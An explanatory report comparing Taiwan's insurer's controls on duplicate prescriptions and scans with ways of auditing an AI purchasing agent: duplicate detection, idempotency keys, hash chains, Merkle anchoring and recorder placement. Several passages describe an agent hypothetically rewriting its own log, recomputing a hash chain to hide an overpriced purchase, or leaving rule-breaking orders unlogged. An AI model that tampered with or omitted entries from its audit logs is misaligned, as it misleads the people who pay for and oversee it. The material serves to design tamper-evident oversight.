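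Taiwan's card already keeps running totals of visits and costs. For the supplier-checking agent, the summary could be "42 reports, $84.00, 126 actions" and a fingerprint of the latest entry, which together need fewer than 100 bytes. The manufacturer could see that the agent had bought two more reports than there were suppliers, but would have to open the full log to find out which two were extra.

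## Duplication: repeated tests, repeated prescriptions and repeated agent actions

After finding its two extra reports, the manufacturer still has to decide whether buying them was a mistake. Taiwan's insurer faces the same question with repeated prescriptions and scans, and has changed its methods several times since 2011.

### When a repeat counts as a duplicate

*A Clinical Decision Support Engine Based on a National Medication Repository* (Yang, Lo and colleagues, 2018) defines two drugs as duplicates if they belong to the same therapeutic class, the patient receives them for overlapping periods, and one of them is clinically redundant. Suppose a clinic gives a patient 28 days of simvastatin, and on day 21 another clinic gives him atorvastatin. Both drugs are statins, which lower cholesterol, and the two prescriptions overlap by eight days.

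A computer can check the drugs' classes and prescription dates. Yang and colleagues flagged two drugs when their codes in the ATC system, an international drug classification, matched down to the fourth of its five levels. These checks don't show whether one of the drugs is redundant. The second doctor may have told the patient to stop taking the first drug, simvastatin, because it gave him muscle pain.

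Researchers and insurers use a time window to identify duplicate tests because a test, unlike a prescription, has no period of use that could overlap with another. *Impact of picture archiving communication systems on rates of duplicate imaging* (You, Yun and Tu, 2008), a Canadian study, counted a scan as a duplicate if it had the same billing code as an earlier one and came within 7, 30 or 60 days of it. The study acknowledges that this includes repeats that patients needed. Such repeats are probably common in Taiwan. *Utilization of CT and MRI scanning in Taiwan, 2000–2017* (Huang, Effendi and colleagues, 2023) cites data from 2004 and 2005 in which 21.5 percent of patients had a repeat scan within 90 days, most often patients with cancer, neurological disorders, or brain or spinal injuries. Doctors often have to scan these patients again to see whether a tumour has shrunk or a bleed has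 grown.

The right window also depends on the test. The National Health Insurance Administration's *115 年醫院總額管理方案品質指標*, a quality indicator for 2026 that seems to apply to hospitals in central Taiwan, sets windows for 14 types of test. The window is 28 days for CT and MRI scans, 7 days for a full blood count and 84 days for carcinoembryonic antigen, a blood marker that doctors use to follow some cancers. The agency's 2019 version covered six tests and used a 28-day window for all of them, so a blood count repeated after ten days used to count against a hospital and no longer does. The 2019 version based each hospital's target on the rates at similar hospitals rather than aiming for zero repeats, and a hospital that exceeded its targets could lose up to 0.1 percent of its approved outpatient payment.

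### From counting duplicates to refusing payment

The insurer began in 2011 with an index that let hospitals and clinics see how often their prescriptions overlapped, but the figures arrived too late for doctors to use during a patient's visit. PharmaCloud, which opened in July 2013, let doctors look up a patient's prescriptions from all providers over the previous three months. The insurer expanded it into MediCloud in 2016, adding test results, operations and discharge summaries, followed by images such as CT and MRI scans in January 2018.

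Doctors could use the system in two ways. They could search a patient's records by hand during the visit. Or, if the patient had given written consent and booked ahead, the hospital could download the records beforehand and have its own software compare them with each new prescription. *Factors Influencing the Use of Health Information Exchange by Physicians* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2021) compared the two methods in a survey of 528 doctors at six hospitals. The doctors found the automatic comparison easier to use.

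The insurer has since automated more of this work. When doctors insert a patient's card, they now see a reminder of the patient's tests from the past six months, according to a former head of the insurer in *User Co-payments in National Health Insurance Are Not Meant to Punish* (2026), an interview with the newspaper United Daily News. According to a National Health Insurance Administration leaflet, version 2.0 of MediCloud automatically warns about repeated drugs and tests, and extends access to nurses, therapists and other staff.

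However, a reminder does little if the hospital wants to repeat a test or prescription. The same former official recalls that when he ran a hospital, he encouraged doctors to order blood tests and X-rays whenever possible because the insurer paid for them. So the insurer also began refusing to pay for duplicates. Cheng and Tsai date the penalty for duplicate drugs to 2017, while *Disputes on Health Insurance Payment Deduction for Medication Duplication* (Lee, 2024) dates its first stage to July 2015. Lee, a doctor, also argues that the insurer has exceeded even the drug regulator's powers.

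The broadest version took effect in January 2019. According to the National Health Insurance Administration, it covers prescriptions of 14 days or more in 60 groups of drugs. If a patient still has more than ten days' supply of, say, blood pressure tablets when a doctor prescribes them again, the insurer refuses to pay for the overlapping days. For five months before the rule took effect, the insurer sent providers monthly reports of what it would have deducted.

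A doctor can justify an early prescription with a code. R001 is for a lost or damaged prescription, and the doctor must first confirm in the central records that the patient never collected the medicine. R002 is for a doctor's absence, R003 for a change of drug or dose, and R005 for a locked or faulty card. R004 covers other reasons, which the doctor must document. These codes let the insurer's computers skip many justified repeats, but the doctor whose payment is at stake chooses the code.

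The insurer has since extended the approach to practitioners of Chinese medicine, some of whom can order blood tests and X-rays. The National Health Insurance Administration's review rules, as revised for August 2026, bar them from ordering a test if the central system already has a result from the past three months. They should also avoid repeating tests for a chronic disease within three months of a Western-medicine doctor's tests, unless the patient has an acute illness, a flare-up or a disease that changes quickly.

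### The 28-day rule for scans

A 2019 rule lets the insurer refuse to pay for an outpatient's CT or MRI scan if the patient had one at a different hospital within the previous 28 days and the second hospital ordered the new scan without looking at the earlier images or report. A doctor who looks and still wants a new scan has complied with the rule, although the insurer can question the scan on other grounds. Huang and colleagues describe the rule more broadly, as a restriction on repeat scanning within 28 days without a proper clinical reason.

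In a case that the Ministry of Health and Welfare decided on appeal, a patient with diagnoses of depression and anxiety had a CT scan on 11 October 2022, and the hospital uploaded the images the same day. On 26 October, a second hospital ordered another CT scan without opening those images. It argued that the doctor had suspected a new problem in the brain, and that many patients don't mention tests they have had elsewhere. The ministry upheld the refusal to pay for the second scan. The suspicion might have justified a new scan, but it did not explain why the second hospital hadn't looked at the existing images.

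The insurer could prove its case because it had recorded the first scan's upload date and whether the second hospital had opened the images. It counts a case against a hospital only after confirming that the earlier images or report were available on the day. Hospitals can also use a code to claim an exemption, for example when the patient has set a PIN or brought a copy of the images (S001), or when the connection has failed (S003).

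A different rule applies to repeats within one hospital. The National Health Insurance Administration reviewed a hospital that had billed for brain CT scans of the same patient on 24 and 27 November 2020. The doctors presumably knew about the first scan, so the rule required them to write the reason for the second in the patient's file. They had not done so, and the hospital lost its appeal.

### Whether duplication fell

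The most direct evidence about the card itself comes from a trial in paediatrics and urology at Wan Fang Hospital from April to June 2007. *Online detection of potential duplicate medications and changes of physician behavior* (Hsu, Yeh and colleagues, 2011) describes how software compared each new prescription with the drugs listed on the patient's card. Doctors read the card in 68 percent of visits, and 2.4 percent of prescriptions contained a possible duplicate. Doctors changed the prescription after 29 percent of the alerts, reviewed it but left it unchanged after 44 percent, and closed the alert at once in the remaining 27 percent. The card therefore led to a change in about 7 of every 1,000 prescriptions.

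Yang and colleagues tried something similar with PharmaCloud at Taipei Medical University Hospital from April to June 2016. The software flagged 13.4 percent of 31,614 prescriptions. Doctors cancelled 42 percent of the flagged drugs and had to select a reason for keeping the rest. The median visit took 4.3 minutes with the software, about 40 seconds longer than without it.

The central database holds a fuller history than the card, which probably explains part of the difference between 2.4 and 13.4 percent. But the later trial also covered many more departments and included only patients who had consented to the download, and those patients may have been taking more drugs. Neither trial can show how many duplicates the hospital would have had without the alerts.

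Doctors across Taiwan came to use the database routinely. *Improvement the Healthcare Quality of Emergency Department after the Cloud-Based System* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports that the national lookup rate rose from 2.9 percent in 2013 to 86.6 percent in 2019. The paper links the rise to bonuses that the government introduced in 2016, but most of the rise came between 2014 (16.6 percent) and 2015 (62.8 percent). According to Lee, the insurer also began refusing to pay for duplicate drugs in 2015, and Wu and colleagues mention that providers look up records to avoid audits.

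Wu and colleagues also repeat a claim that overlapping prescriptions fell by more than half from 2014 to 2018 in six groups of drugs, including those for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. This is a before-and-after comparison, and the insurer introduced bonuses, lists of patients with duplicates, and payment refusals during those years, so we can't credit the fall to the lookups alone. They give a current duplication rate of 5.8 percent, the same rate Yang and colleagues found at one hospital in 2016, so it should not be read as a national figure.

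Two studies come closer to isolating the effect of lookups. Lin and Cheng (2018), in *The impact of a medication record sharing program among diabetes patients*, followed 106,508 people with diabetes from 2013 to 2014 and compared the quarter whose records doctors looked up most often with everyone else. If lookups prevented duplicates, the duplication rate should have fallen further in the first group.

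| | 2013 | 2014 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplication rate, frequent lookups | 54.1% | 46.4% | −7.8 points |
| Duplication rate, fewer lookups | 63.7% | 54.1% | −9.6 points |
| Days of overlap, frequent lookups | 8.5 | 4.1 | −4.4 days |
| Days of overlap, fewer lookups | 11.3 | 5.0 | −6.3 days |

Duplication fell slightly less among patients with frequent lookups. After statistical adjustment, their odds of a duplicate after the programme began were 11 percent higher than the comparison would predict. Lin and Cheng suggest that the general improvement came from alerts in hospitals' prescribing software rather than from doctors reading the records. But PharmaCloud was open to both groups, so the study can't show what would have happened without it, and lookups were still rare during the period studied.

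A later doctoral thesis covers the years when they became common. Lin (2019), in *The association between NHI Medi-Cloud inquiry, medication usage and care outcome*, followed 320,980 people aged 50 or over with at least two chronic conditions from 2013 to 2017. This time duplication fell more among patients whose records doctors looked up consistently. But when Lin separated the drugs, the extra fall was significant only for the six groups in the insurer's duplicate-drug scheme. Doctors had looked up records for patients on other drugs at least as often, without a significant effect. (The thesis's English summary also warns that more lookups may not bring a greater reduction, which is hard to reconcile with the main result.)

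The thesis suggests that lookups helped mainly where a duplicate could cost the provider money. This is plausible but uncertain, because the insurer presumably chose drugs that were often duplicated, which left more room for duplication to fall. *The use of a CPOE log for the analysis of physicians' behavior* also provides some evidence against it. The study examined how doctors at one hospital responded to reminders in their prescribing software and found no apparent effect from the insurer's payment policy. Workload, the price of the drug and resistance from patients mattered more.

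Cheng and Tsai report that duplicates persist among patients with several chronic conditions, and they tried to enlist these patients' help by sending reminder letters. The letters went to 11,000 people in July 2019 and cost about US$3 each. Of the 841 people who returned a questionnaire, 293 had asked their doctor to check their prescriptions. These 293 were 35 percent of those who replied but less than 3 percent of those who received the questionnaire. The study did not measure whether they then received fewer duplicates.

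### The savings figures

The saving from fewer duplicates is an estimate of what the insurer would otherwise have spent, minus what it did spend. Published estimates of this saving for Taiwan vary widely. The figures in the last column of the table are based on assumed rates of NT$30 to the US dollar and NT$1 to the point.

| Source | Saving on | Period | Reported saving | Rough yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
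| National Health Insurance Administration, leaflet on MediCloud | Repeated drugs | 2014–2021 | NT$10.97 billion | NT$1.4 billion |
| National Health Insurance Administration, older web page | All medication | 2015 | NT$10.4 billion | NT$10.4 billion |
| National Health Insurance Administration, leaflet on MediCloud | Repeated tests | 2018–2021 | 1.64 billion points | NT$0.4 billion |
| Wu and colleagues | Repeated imaging | From 2018 | US$3.48 million a month | NT$1.3 billion |
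| Huang and colleagues | Tests, mainly CT scans | July–December 2017 | US$38.86 million | NT$2.3 billion |

The leaflet also includes a figure of NT$6.21 million a month, which appears to be what patients save on travel and copies of their images. Judging by the units and dates, the NT$10.97 billion figure is for drugs and the figure of 1.64 billion points is for tests.

The insurer's two figures for drugs can't measure the same thing, because the figure for 2015 alone is almost as large as the one for eight years. The 2015 estimate includes the effect of routine audits, so it may cover much more than duplicates.

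Huang and colleagues quote a saving of US$38.86 million on CT scans in six months, but the figure comes from a news article and looks too high. The insurer spent 10.4 billion points on CT scans in 2017, so the saving would be more than a fifth of its CT spending for that half-year. Huang and colleagues' own data show the number of CT scans rising by 3 percent that year, so a saving that large is possible only if the number would otherwise have risen very sharply.

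### Shared images in Ontario

The Canadian study, by You and colleagues, tests the assumption that doctors who can see an old scan will order fewer new ones. Ten hospitals in southwestern Ontario replaced film with a shared digital system between June 2004 and December 2005, at a cost of C$18 million. The study used insurance claims from nine of them to compare the year before the change with the year after. The share of X-rays repeated within 30 days fell from 6.9 to 6.3 percent, but the share for CT scans rose from 6.6 to 7.1 percent. Even with the largest reduction the study found, the hospitals would avoid only about 630 X-rays a year, worth C$18,900.

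Most users of the system believed it had reduced duplicates. You et al. suggest that easy access to old images may have encouraged doctors to order new ones for comparison. But CT use was rising throughout Ontario, so the system may have prevented some repeats without the total showing it. The study had no control group and counted only repeats at the same hospital, whereas Taiwan's system was meant to prevent repeats at different hospitals. Ontario's doctors also didn't risk losing payment if they failed to look at earlier images.

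### When an agent's action is a duplicate

An agent's action is a duplicate if it calls the same service with the same inputs as an earlier action and nothing relevant has changed in between.

An agent might repeat a search in different words, such as "Harbour Metals revenue" and later "annual sales of Harbour Metals Ltd". A program that looks for identical inputs would miss this repeat, and a looser one might flag two different searches as repeats. For company reports, the manufacturer can avoid much of the problem by logging the company's registration number instead of its name. Two sellers may also offer the same information, much as two clinics may prescribe different statins, so a strict reading of "same service" would miss some waste.

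If the fingerprints of two results match, the second purchase brought nothing new. Different fingerprints don't prove that the content changed, because a report that prints its download time on the first page will have a new fingerprint every time. A version number or "last updated" date from the seller is more reliable. A language model often words its answer to the same question differently, so for repeated calls to a model the auditor should compare the inputs instead.

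A repeated action may also be justified by a change made during the task, as when a programming agent reads a file, edits it and reads it again to check the edit. Some information also becomes outdated with time. An exchange rate may be out of date within minutes and a company report within months, so each service needs its own window, like Taiwan's 7 days for a blood count and 84 for a cancer marker.

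The agent often can't know whether a report has changed before buying it, so an auditor who judges only by the result will blame or credit the agent for luck. Taiwan's 28-day rule avoids this by testing whether the doctor looked at the earlier scan before ordering another. The manufacturer could likewise require the agent to search its own log before each purchase and, if it finds an earlier copy, to check the seller's "last updated" date. An auditor can verify from the log that both checks came before the order. Better still, the purchasing tool can make the checks itself and block duplicate orders, as hospital software can warn a doctor before the patient leaves.

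### Retries and idempotency keys

Some duplicate purchases are accidental. Suppose the purchasing tool orders a report. The seller charges $2 and sends the report, but the connection fails before it arrives. After 30 seconds the tool stops waiting (a timeout). It can't tell whether the order was lost on the way to the seller or the report was lost on the way back. If it orders again, the seller may charge another $2, but if it doesn't, the manufacturer may never get the report.

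Retrying is harmless when an operation is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting an agent's spending limit to $100 is idempotent, but raising it by $100 is not. Placing an order is not idempotent either, unless the seller can recognise a repeat.

An idempotency key lets a seller distinguish a retried order from a new one. Before the first attempt, the purchasing tool generates a unique string, such as "k-7f3a", and sends it with the order. Any retry uses the same string. The seller stores each key with the outcome of the order. When a known key arrives, the seller returns the stored outcome and makes no new charge. Many payment services work this way. The seller should also reject a known key that arrives with a different order, and has to handle two copies that arrive at the same moment. Sellers usually delete old keys after a while, so a very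 late retry may still count as a new order.

The software around the model has to supply the key and keep it the same across retries. If the model places the order again after an error message, the tool may treat this as a new order and generate a new key, and the seller will charge twice. The key also won't stop an agent from repeating a purchase from an hour earlier if the agent has lost the record of it. The tool could calculate the key from the company number, report type and version, so that any second order for the same version has the same key. The seller could then detect both kinds of repeat, as long as it still has the key on file.

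For an audit, the log should record each attempt, with the key and the amount charged. If three attempts have the same key and only one $2 charge, the connection was probably poor. If all three were charged, the manufacturer has grounds to ask the seller for $4 back.

### Sixty purchases

In its next review, the manufacturer has the agent check 51 suppliers. The agent places 60 orders at $2 each, for a total of $120. To look for duplicates, an auditor first groups the orders by company number and type of report. This gives 51 groups, nine of which contain two orders.

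The auditor then compares the two reports in each of the nine groups. In three groups, the seller had published a new version between the purchases. In the other six, both reports have the same version number and fingerprint.

| Orders | Number | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| First purchase of a report | 51 | $102 |
| Repeat, new version | 3 | $6 |
| Repeat, same version | 6 | $12 |
| Total | 60 | $120 |

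The manufacturer has wasted $12, or 10 percent of the bill. An auditor who counted every repeat, as You and colleagues did with scans, would have put the waste at $18.

The log can also help explain the six wasteful orders. Suppose two came about 30 seconds after a timeout and had no idempotency key, and the other four came more than an hour after a successful purchase, when the agent had read so much else that the first report was no longer in the model's context window. Idempotency keys would have saved $4, and searching the log before each order would have saved the other $8.

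### Two agents that check each other's work

The definition works poorly when repetition is the purpose. Suppose the manufacturer adds a second agent to check the first agent's assessments of the company's ten largest suppliers. The second agent buys the ten reports again, reads them and writes its own assessments. Because the service and the inputs are the same and no report has changed, the rule flags all ten purchases and all ten readings.

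The second agent's purchases are wasteful because it could have used the first agent's copies. It might have bought its own in case those files were damaged or altered, but if the seller publishes a fingerprint for each report, the agent can check them for free. Reading the same reports again is useful, because the manufacturer is paying for a second opinion and the first agent may have misread them. So the auditor has to judge each action separately, and needs to know which agent took it and why.

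A "purpose" field in the log could mark the second reading as a check, much as code R003 marks a change of dose. But an agent that can justify any repeat by calling it a check has no reason to stop. Two agents might keep checking each other's comments and replies, using tokens on every round. The manufacturer can limit this by deciding in advance which assessments get a second opinion and applying the original definition of a duplicate to everything after that. Another check would then be a duplicate unless one of the agents had changed something since the last round, for example if the first agent had revised its assessment in response to a comment.

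## Whether the agent can alter its own log

The auditor found $12 of wasteful purchases by reading the agent's log. If the agent had been able to edit the log first, it could have removed the six wasteful orders and left 54 that looked sensible.

An agent that can write to the place where its log is stored can change any entry. Signatures don't prevent this if the agent also holds the signing key, because it can sign the altered log. So at least one of three things has to be out of the agent's reach: the program that records its actions, the key, or a copy of the log. The copy can be just a 32-byte fingerprint, which is enough to show that a log of any length has changed.

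The risk also depends on who might change the log. The model can act only through the harness, the software around it, which usually writes the log. The operator controls both the model and the harness. A safeguard that stops the model from changing the log may not stop the operator, who may have a stronger motive to change a bill.

### Tamper-resistant and tamper-evident logs

A tamper-resistant log is hard to change, while a tamper-evident log may be easy to change but shows anyone who checks it that it was changed. Taiwan's card relies mainly on tamper resistance, because its chip responds only to the insurer's readers. Software logs rely mainly on tamper evidence, because no cryptographic method can stop somebody from deleting a file. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, a 1990s paper by Schneier and Kelsey, explains that preventing deletion takes hardware that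 can write but not erase, such as a recordable CD or a paper printout. It mentions an investigator who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

The two approaches can work together. One of Schneier and Kelsey's examples is an electronic wallet, which might be a smart card. Its tamper resistance should keep most attackers out but will sometimes fail, so the wallet also keeps a tamper-evident log for the bank to inspect.

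Officials sometimes ask for more than either approach can provide. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how agents can log their actions and intent "in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner". No log is strictly tamper-proof, because somebody with access to the disk can always destroy it. The passage is one of a list of questions for public comment and sets no requirement, although Surapani and colleagues describe the draft as a call for logs that agents cannot tamper with. NIST has since released a summary of the comments and is still accepting more, according to its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* page.

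### A hash chain of three purchases

In a hash chain, each entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it. Here is a chain of three purchases, with invented fingerprints shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Purchase | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harbour Metals, standard report, $2.00 | 0000 | a1f4 |
| 2 | Northgate Steel, premium report, $6.00 | a1f4 | 7c20 |
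| 3 | Orme Castings, standard report, $2.00 | 7c20 | e95b |

Suppose the agent should have bought the standard report on Northgate Steel, and it tries to hide its mistake by changing $6.00 to $2.00 in entry 2. That changes the entry's fingerprint to 3d88, but entry 3 still contains the old one, 7c20, so anyone who recomputes the chain will find a mismatch.

But the agent can recompute the chain too. It replaces 7c20 with 3d88 in entry 3, which changes that entry's fingerprint from e95b to 0b16. There is no entry 4, so the chain is consistent again. In a log of a million entries, the agent might have to recompute a million fingerprints, which takes an ordinary computer a few seconds.

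The manufacturer can still detect the change if it kept a copy of e95b, the last fingerprint in the original chain, somewhere the agent can't write. The altered log ends in 0b16, and the agent has no feasible way to change a price and keep e95b as the last fingerprint.

The manufacturer should also keep a count of the entries, because if the agent deletes entry 3, the first two still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening the work of AI agents that design genetic sequences, makes the same point about its own log. The system's checking program accepts both a final fingerprint and an entry count from outside. The paper also acknowledges that in the current release, one administrator controls both the log and the checking program and could rewrite the log and recompute the chain.

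Another option is to mix a secret key into each fingerprint, so that nobody without the key can recompute the chain. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test of such a chain on logs of ten entries. The check detected all 500 tampering attempts, 100 for each of five kinds of tampering. This result assumes that the attacker doesn't have the key, and the test didn't include removing entries from the end of the log.

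### Changing the key after every entry

The machine that writes the log needs the key, so anyone who takes over the machine gets the key as well. Schneier and Kelsey's solution is to change it constantly. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere both start with the same secret key. After each entry, the logging machine hashes its key to get the next one and erases the old one. In simplified form:

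next key = H(current key)

Suppose an attacker takes over after entry 500. The attacker finds the key for entry 501 but can't run the hash function backwards to find the key for entry 500, so they can't forge that entry or any earlier one. They can delete those entries, but the trusted machine can compute every key from the first one and will detect the loss when the two machines next communicate.

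From entry 501 onwards, the attacker can write anything. Schneier and Kelsey say that no security measure can protect entries written after a takeover. Kelsey later repeated the warning in an email quoted by Travis H. (2006) in *Interesting bit of a quote*, saying that these logs work only if the machine is trustworthy when it writes them. This limit is more serious for agents than for a server that somebody breaks into after it has been running normally, because an agent's harness may be faulty from its first action, leaving no trustworthy early entries to protect.

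Schneier and Kelsey also note that their method is unnecessary if the logging machine has a fast, reliable connection to the trusted one, because the machine can then send each entry as soon as it writes it. Most agents have such a connection because they work through online services. The manufacturer's simplest protection is therefore to have every entry go straight to storage it controls, where the agent has permission to add entries but not to change or delete them.

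### Merkle trees and anchoring

The operator may not want to hand over the full log, which could reveal its methods or other customers' data. It can instead deposit a fingerprint of the log, which is called anchoring. Bindschaedler and colleagues designed the Agent Flight Recorder to do this after every batch of events. Most of their tests used batches of 100 events.

The recorder first combines the fingerprints of all the events in the batch into one, using a structure called a Merkle tree. If the batch has four events, A, B, C and D, the recorder joins the fingerprints of A and B and hashes the result, and does the same for C and D. It then joins those two hashes and hashes the result to get the final fingerprint, called the root.

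To prove to the customer that C was in the batch without revealing the others, the operator sends C, the fingerprint of D, and the combined fingerprint of A and B. The customer hashes C, joins the result to D's fingerprint and hashes again, then joins that to the combined fingerprint of A and B and hashes once more. If the final hash matches the root, C was in the batch.

For a batch of 100, the number of fingerprints shrinks at each level as follows, with the last one duplicated where a level has an odd number:

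100 → 50 → 25 → 13 → 7 → 4 → 2 → 1

That is seven steps, and each step needs one extra fingerprint of 32 bytes:

7 × 32 = 224 bytes

Sending the fingerprints of all 99 other events would take 3,168 bytes. The saving grows with batch size, because a batch of 1,000 needs only ten fingerprints, or 320 bytes.

The recorder then links each batch to the one before:

R_t = H(M_t || R_{t-1})

Here M_t is the root for batch t, R_{t-1} is the value the recorder deposited for the previous batch, the two bars stand for joining two values end to end, and H is the hash function SHA-256. For the first batch, which has no predecessor, the recorder uses 32 zero bytes in place of R_{t-1}. Only R_t and a reference to the previous deposit leave the operator's system. To finish checking event C, the customer needs the 224-byte proof and R_{t-1}, which the customer can read from the previous deposit. If the operator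 later removes all of batch 7, the deposited value for batch 8 will not match one computed from the value for batch 6.

### Edits, deletions, reordering and divergent copies

Editing an entry, for example by changing a price, gives it a new fingerprint that no longer leads to the root. Deleting an entry leaves the next one pointing to a missing fingerprint. Reordering entries breaks the same links. Reordering would matter to the manufacturer if the agent had to check its own log before each purchase, because swapping two entries could make a check done after a purchase appear to come before it.

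Divergent copies are harder to detect. The operator could keep two logs, showing the manufacturer one with 60 orders and an outside auditor another with 54. Each log can have a perfect chain and correct roots, so neither reader would notice unless they compared the logs with each other or with the same anchor. Under the Flight Recorder's design, if the operator anchors both versions, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct.

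Bindschaedler and colleagues tested all four kinds of tampering on a simulated log of 10,000 events. They tried each kind at ten positions, including the last two.

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, trees and anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deletion | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Divergent copies | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

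The 90 percent means the chain detected changes at nine of ten positions. It missed changes to the final event because no later entry contained that event's fingerprint. There were no false alarms.

These figures show that the software behaves as its design implies, but they don't measure how often a real attacker would succeed. The results for Merkle trees alone also assume that the attacker can't replace the stored roots. Someone who can rewrite the events and recompute every root can hide the change, as the agent did when it repaired its chain of three purchases.

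Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the recorder's speed in 30 runs of a similar simulation, with eight kinds of tool call and about 15 percent of calls overlapping with others. The hash chain takes up most of the 48 microseconds per event. Roughly one event in a hundred takes much longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the recorder has to close the batch and prepare the deposit. They also replayed 38 events from five real runs of SWE-agent, an agent that fixes software, and found that the full recorder took about 14 microseconds more per event than plain logging. In either case, an agent that waits half a second for a web page would not be noticeably slower.

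### The price of an anchor

The Flight Recorder deposits its fingerprints on a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together so that no single party can rewrite it. Bindschaedler and colleagues made 100 deposits on a test network and measured the computing work each required. From this they estimated that depositing fingerprints for 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum, a major blockchain, and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Both estimates depend on assumed fees and an assumed price for Ethereum's currency. On the cheaper network, the manufacturer's 60 purchases, with three tool calls each, would need two deposits and cost about half a cent.

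The agent or its operator can still rewrite any events that the recorder has not yet anchored. Smaller batches leave less time for this but cost more. The table uses the cheaper network and assumes one event per second.

| Events per batch | Longest wait for an anchor | Cost per 100,000 events |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $0.23 |

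An operator could also delay a deposit to give itself time to change the log, so somebody has to check that the deposits arrive regularly. If the operator loses the logged events, the anchor can't restore them, and the fingerprint proves only that a log once existed.

Many payers don't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits. Two companies that can agree on a referee may do better with a timestamping authority, which signs a fingerprint together with the time, or with a transparency log. A transparency log is a public Merkle tree to which its operator can only add entries. The best-known ones record the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Schneier and Kelsey suggested doing without a referee by having machines regularly enter each other's latest fingerprints in their own logs.

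A blockchain is most useful when the parties to a dispute have never agreed on whom to trust. The manufacturer and the agent's operator already have a contract, so the operator could instead email the manufacturer a signed copy of R_t after each batch.

### Actions missing from the log

Anchoring protects only the events that reach the recorder. If the agent places 61 orders but logs only 60, all 60 entries are still genuine, the chain is intact and every anchor matches. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that the Flight Recorder does not aim to guarantee a complete log.

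Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that better cryptography can't expose actions an agent leaves out of its log. Suppose the agent in our example placed 60 orders, all within the rules, and logged every one. Now suppose it also placed a 61st order that broke the rules and didn't log it. The log, its signatures and its anchors are the same in both cases, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both. That auditor can never safely conclude that every order followed the rules, because the conclusion would be wrong in the second case. Finding a violation is easier, since one genuine order that broke the rules is enough.

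Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, demonstrated the problem with aider, a coding agent. They added a hash chain to aider's log. In 14 runs they made aider leave the model's reply out of the log, and in 14 runs they made it log a sentence that the model had never written. The chain passed its check every time.

Logs can also lose actions by accident. SWE-agent accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and asked for another, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. With one of the three models that Dai and colleagues used, this or a similar rejection left gaps in the logs of 19 out of 28 runs. The rejected calls never ran, so they couldn't have bought anything. But the model's seller would normally charge for the tokens in a rejected reply, and a customer who compared the bill with the log might wrongly suspect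 an overcharge. Of 365 unaltered logs, only 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. Dai and colleagues removed, rewrote or invented one small piece in each of 115 logs, then asked readers whether the altered logs and the originals had been tampered with. The most cautious of three AI models identified 49 percent of the altered logs and wrongly suspected 5 percent of the originals. Another identified 85 percent but wrongly suspected 42 percent of the originals. Panels of three people identified 37 percent and wrongly suspected 10 percent.

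The researchers also kept a second log outside the harness, at the points where the harness contacted the model and the computer it was working on. In a separate set of runs, a program that compared the two logs found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. An item that appeared only in the outside log had been left out of the harness's log, and an item that appeared only in the harness's log had been made up.

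Taiwan's insurer can sometimes spot a missing visit from a gap in the card's sequence numbers. The Flight Recorder also numbers its entries, but an action that never reaches it gets no number and so leaves no gap. The seller could help by numbering the manufacturer's orders consecutively. If the agent's log then contained orders 1 to 37 and 39 to 61, the manufacturer would know to ask about order 38.

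The manufacturer already has one outside record, the seller's bill. If the bill lists 61 reports and the log lists 60 purchases, at least one is wrong, but the difference doesn't show which. In Zhao's invented example, an agent's signed log lists three emails, while the company's mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The log may have lost an entry, the agent may have sent an email by a route that wasn't logged, or a person may have used the same account. The manufacturer can rule out a shared account as the explanation by giving the agent its own account with the seller.

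### Where to put the recorder

Most developers put the recorder inside the agent's own software, which is the easiest place for it. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build agents, and found none with a log that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

A recorder inside the software can still guard against the model. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a design in which the harness runs each tool and signs a receipt with a key that the model can't access. If the model claims to have run a search that never took place, there will be no receipt for it. But the operator controls the harness and the key, so it could forge any receipt.

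A gateway is a separate program that passes the agent's requests to outside services and records them. It can keep working correctly when the agent's own software fails. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) ranks agents on a five-level trust scale and recommends such a recorder, with its own signing key, for the top three levels. Agents on the bottom two levels, whose identity no outside authority has vouched for, may keep their own logs if they declare it.

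Sharif's draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, also calls for some log entries to be written before the actions they describe. If a high-risk system is about to spend money, the recorder has to log the authorisation first and the result afterwards. This way, an agent could not wait to see how a purchase turned out before deciding whether to log it.

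The draft expires in February 2027 unless renewed. Another IETF draft, from a working group and discussed by Zhao, requires audit records to be tamper-evident. In a third IETF draft, the platform that runs the log signs the entries, so the agent never holds the key. All three drafts are works in progress.

Sharif reasons that an independent recorder has no incentive to leave anything out, but that depends on who runs it. If the gateway's operator earns more when the agent uses more tokens, the gateway protects the log from the agent, but the operator can still change it. A gateway also misses any request that takes another route. The manufacturer could block the main alternative route by storing its password for the seller's site only in the gateway, so that the agent can't order directly.

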